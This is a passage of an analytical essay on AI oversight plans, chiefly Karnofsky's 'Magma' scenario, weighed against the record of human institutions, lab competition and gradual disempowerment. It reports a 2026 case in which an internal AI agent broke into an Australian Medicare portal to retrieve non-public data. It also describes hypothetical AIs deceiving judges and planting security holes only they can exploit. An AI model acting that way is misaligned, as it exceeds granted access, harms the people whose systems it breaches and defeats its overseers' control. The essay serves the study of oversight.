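The judges in that experiment lacked information, though, not the intelligence to understand it. Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, again with AI judges weaker than the debaters. Debate still beat direct answers when the judge lacked access to a text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The latter tasks are closer to what Magma would face with a very capable AI, whose supervisors might have all the relevant facts and still not see what follows from them. Neither experiment tested AIs that wanted to deceive the judge for reasons of their own. Karnofsky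 notes that if Magma were overwhelmed by disputes it could not judge, this would at least be good evidence of a serious alignment problem.

Human institutions also have the advantage that even the most gifted official is not vastly more capable than everyone else, while Magma's AI might become vastly more capable than its supervisors. Karnofsky imagines asking such an AI for security improvements and receiving suggestions that look clearly good but create new vulnerabilities that only the AI can exploit. His plan to promote trusted systems in small steps is meant to prevent such a large gap in capability, and Magma would have to keep the gap small with every new generation of AI.

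## Whether the record of human institutions counts against the plan

Karnofsky's tools may not be to blame for the state of the world, even if people use the same tools on each other. The commenter on *Response to Holden's alignment plan* also thinks it unfair to compare all human organisations with one that people might build specifically to make AI safe. Most organisations never set out to promote human flourishing. A shoe company, for example, exists to sell shoes and has to fit into a system of businesses and charities that is largely an accident of history. If organisations like this have raised existential risk, that is weak evidence about what Magma could achieve by deliberately pursuing AI safety.

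Flint's best answer is that Magma would be an ordinary organisation too. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), describes how real AI labs, once fairly academic and cautious, came under commercial pressure. Language models need so much computing power that nobody can run a leading lab as a nonprofit or a rich company's side project any more. The labs came to depend on corporate partners, who want products quickly and more control over the research. So the accidents of history that the commenter mentions shape AI companies as well. This makes the comparison fairer, but Flint still has to show that the record is bad and that the tools are at fault.

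### The record

People have raised existential risk over the long run. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, nearly all of them without any technology that could wipe them out. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of causing extinction each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 each century, the chance of survival would be about 82%. The natural risk is therefore probably very low.

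Ord's estimates of the human-made risk are much higher. According to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), he put the total risk this century at 1 in 6. He gave natural pandemics a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe and engineered ones 1 in 30, over 300 times higher. AI was the largest risk at 1 in 10, while nuclear war and climate change were 1 in 1,000 each. These are rough personal judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they show only the right order of magnitude. But the estimate for engineered pandemics is enough on its own to support Flint, who leaves AI out of the historical comparison.

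Flint also says that institutions push the risk up "year by year", which is harder to support. When Ord revisited his estimates in February 2024, he thought none had moved far. He judged that nuclear risk was up, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026. He thought climate risk was down, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics and AI, the two largest risks.

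Institutions have also had successes. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations ratified it, and the ozone layer is now recovering. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. This was a successful case of the kind of independent inspection that Flint compares to Karnofsky's checks and balances.

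The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after a campaign in which rival superpowers cooperated. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century but was never likely to end humanity, so its eradication is better evidence that institutions can cooperate than that they can control existential risk.

### Technology and the checks on it

To argue from the record of human institutions that checks and balances don't work, Flint needs to show that existential risk would be no higher if institutions had developed the same technology without them. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and cars killed almost nobody before 1900, but that doesn't show that brakes don't work. To judge brakes, we would have to compare cars with and without them.

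Flint's earlier essay complicates this argument by attributing the rise in risk to humanity's growing power. Ancient governments also had officials who watched one another, but they could not cause a global catastrophe because they had no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. If technology explains the increase in risk, these checks may have made the increase smaller.

Ord's account of climate change shows how to separate such causes. Part of the improvement came from human action, which moved emissions away from the worst of the standard scenarios. The rest came from better evidence. Scientists had thought that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and they narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C. Institutions deserve credit only for the first part. Nobody has done a similar calculation for the checks inside institutions, and it would be much harder.

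Flint could reply that checks that make each system safer may still raise the total risk by making people willing to build more dangerous systems, just as people drive faster because they have brakes. A government that could not trust its officers would hesitate to build thousands of nuclear weapons, and a company that trusts its inspections may build an AI it would otherwise not build. Magma would be tempted in the same way whenever its tests found no problems.

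### What a bad total shows

Suppose the world has 100 institutions. Ninety-five of them each lower existential risk by 1 unit, and the other five each raise it by 30. Total risk then rises by 5 × 30 − 95 × 1 = 55 units, even though 95% of the institutions reduce it.

Whether the tools failed depends on who used them. If the 95 used them and the five did not, every institution with the tools lowered the risk, and the obvious remedy is to make the other five adopt them. If all 100 used them, the tools were not enough to stop the five, but they may still have helped. Without them, each of the five might have raised the risk by 50 units, in which case the tools prevented 100 units of risk. Or the five might never have grown large enough to be dangerous without the tools, in which case the tools made things worse. The total is 55 in every case, so we can't tell from the total which of these happened.

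Some of the most dangerous institutions do use such tools. Nuclear forces have rules that stop one person from launching a weapon alone, and laboratories that study dangerous pathogens work under strict safety standards. In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023), Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recounts what a former lab worker told him about these standards. The worker said that staff generally did as little for safety as they could get away with, and that their leaders argued for the lowest safety category they could. Ord says that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether covid escaped from a laboratory, yet research that makes pathogens more dangerous has continued much as before.

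This evidence favours Flint because it suggests that the five had the tools and used them badly. Flint can add that humanity has to survive the combined effects of all institutions, however well most of them behave. Magma would need some assurance that it would not misuse its tools as the five did.

### Why companies find it hard to stop

Arnold mainly discusses the family of step-by-step plans that includes Karnofsky's. Arnold assumes that the technical methods work. Such a plan then depends on the company using the methods every time and pausing indefinitely if the next system would be too dangerous, a condition its supporters rarely state.

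Pausing is hard for ordinary reasons. The signs of danger may be subtle, and people are slow to notice facts that would force them to abandon a major project. A manager who pauses a project must find other work for the staff, some of whom will fear for their jobs and push back. Researchers who disagree can leave and continue the work at a less careful company. Written procedures don't solve this, because employees who don't believe in the danger tend to follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Arnold thinks that everyone with power in the company, including its engineers, must see staying ready to stop as one of their main responsibilities.

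Some organisations, which researchers call high-reliability organisations, handle dangerous technology with very few failures. The standard examples are nuclear power plants, airports and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Arnold notes that the carriers rely on 18-year-olds with six months of training. These cases count against any claim that human institutions cannot be trusted with dangerous technology, but Arnold found few others.

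Hospitals have tried to copy them. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported a large fall in serious safety events after spending eight years overhauling its management and culture. Arnold is not sure whether to believe the figures and could not tell exactly what they measured. Even if the figures are right, the overhaul took at least four times as long as Magma has. Hospitals also find out quickly when they have killed a patient, and everyone there wants to avoid that, whereas an AI company may get no clear warning.

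Arnold gives good support to Flint's point about the limits of familiar tools, but suggests a different remedy. Magma might use a theory of trustworthiness to decide when to stop, but it would still need people willing to stop.

### The Medicare breach

A 2026 breach in Australia showed how OpenAI, a leading AI company, behaved as a supervisor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

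OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, by emailing the responsible agency's inbox for security tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The government was also slow, as its staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days.

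Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI conceded in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that it should have responded better. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese then praised the company for being constructive and open since the disclosure.

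Better tools might have shortened the first part of the delay. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done, and Karnofsky wants AI reviewers partly because people cannot read billions of runs. But after recording the breach, OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, and no method of inspecting an AI would have shortened that delay. The company did find and report the breach itself, so its checks had some value, and one incident is little evidence of how often they fail. Still, this was a minor breach, and Magma might have far less time to respond to a serious one.

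### Competition between institutions

A company that supervises its AI well may still feel unable to slow down, just as two countries with perfectly disciplined armies can still end up in an arms race. Ord describes a commercial version from 2023, when Microsoft released a powerful but badly misaligned chatbot to challenge Google's search business. Google responded by merging its two AI labs and concentrating on larger language models that it could put into products immediately. Ord worries that this kind of race makes it much harder for labs to stop in an emergency.

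If most of the danger comes from competition, it is unfair to blame tools that people use inside institutions, since a company's review board has no authority over its rivals. Flint could answer that treaties and regulators are also human institutions, and they have not stopped these races. That is a fair defence of premise 2, but it also creates a problem for Flint's remedy, because a theory that made one company's AI trustworthy would not restrain a competitor that ignored it.

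Karnofsky knows that a single incautious company could cause failure. Two researchers who extended his scenario in 2022, with feedback from him, gave cooperation a larger role. In their version, Magma would help other careful companies align their AI. The leading companies would also agree to deploy whichever system was best aligned, no matter who built it. The researchers thought Karnofsky would probably accept this.

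They argue that alignment depends partly on luck, so the company that invests most in safety may not end up with the safest AI. They imagine one company with a 10% chance of producing a fully aligned AI and another with a 4% chance. After testing its AI, the first company will more often than not conclude that its chance has fallen below 4%, and should then prefer to let the other go ahead.

To see why, suppose the test flags 80% of misaligned AIs and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. The chance that it flags the first company's AI is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and a flagged AI has a 0.01 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.4% chance of being aligned. So there is a 73% chance that the first company should stand aside, which few companies would do without a prior agreement. The two researchers put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at 25% and 56% respectively, even with all its precautions.

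### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could remain even if every AI did what its operators asked. Institutions already follow incentives that the people in them only partly control. Companies that give up profit for the public good lose ground to competitors, and the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and culture.

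Yet Kulveit and colleagues judge institutions more favorably than Flint does, calling today's economies, states and cultures "fairly aligned" with what people want. They think this is largely because institutions need people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

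AI could remove this protection. If it did most of the work and ran the security forces, a government could neglect its citizens without weakening itself. The record of human institutions would then make us too optimistic about future ones, because past institutions had a safeguard that the new ones would lack.

Checks between institutions might not replace the safeguard. Suppose a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. This helps with the economic problem, but it leaves those people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Honest AI could warn them, but they would still have to act together against the interests of whoever was gaining from the change.

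*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may be wrong, since a society that was breaking down might also stop producing better AI. Nobody has yet seen a state that can do without people altogether. Kulveit and colleagues' nearest example is states funded by oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and tend to involve them less in politics.
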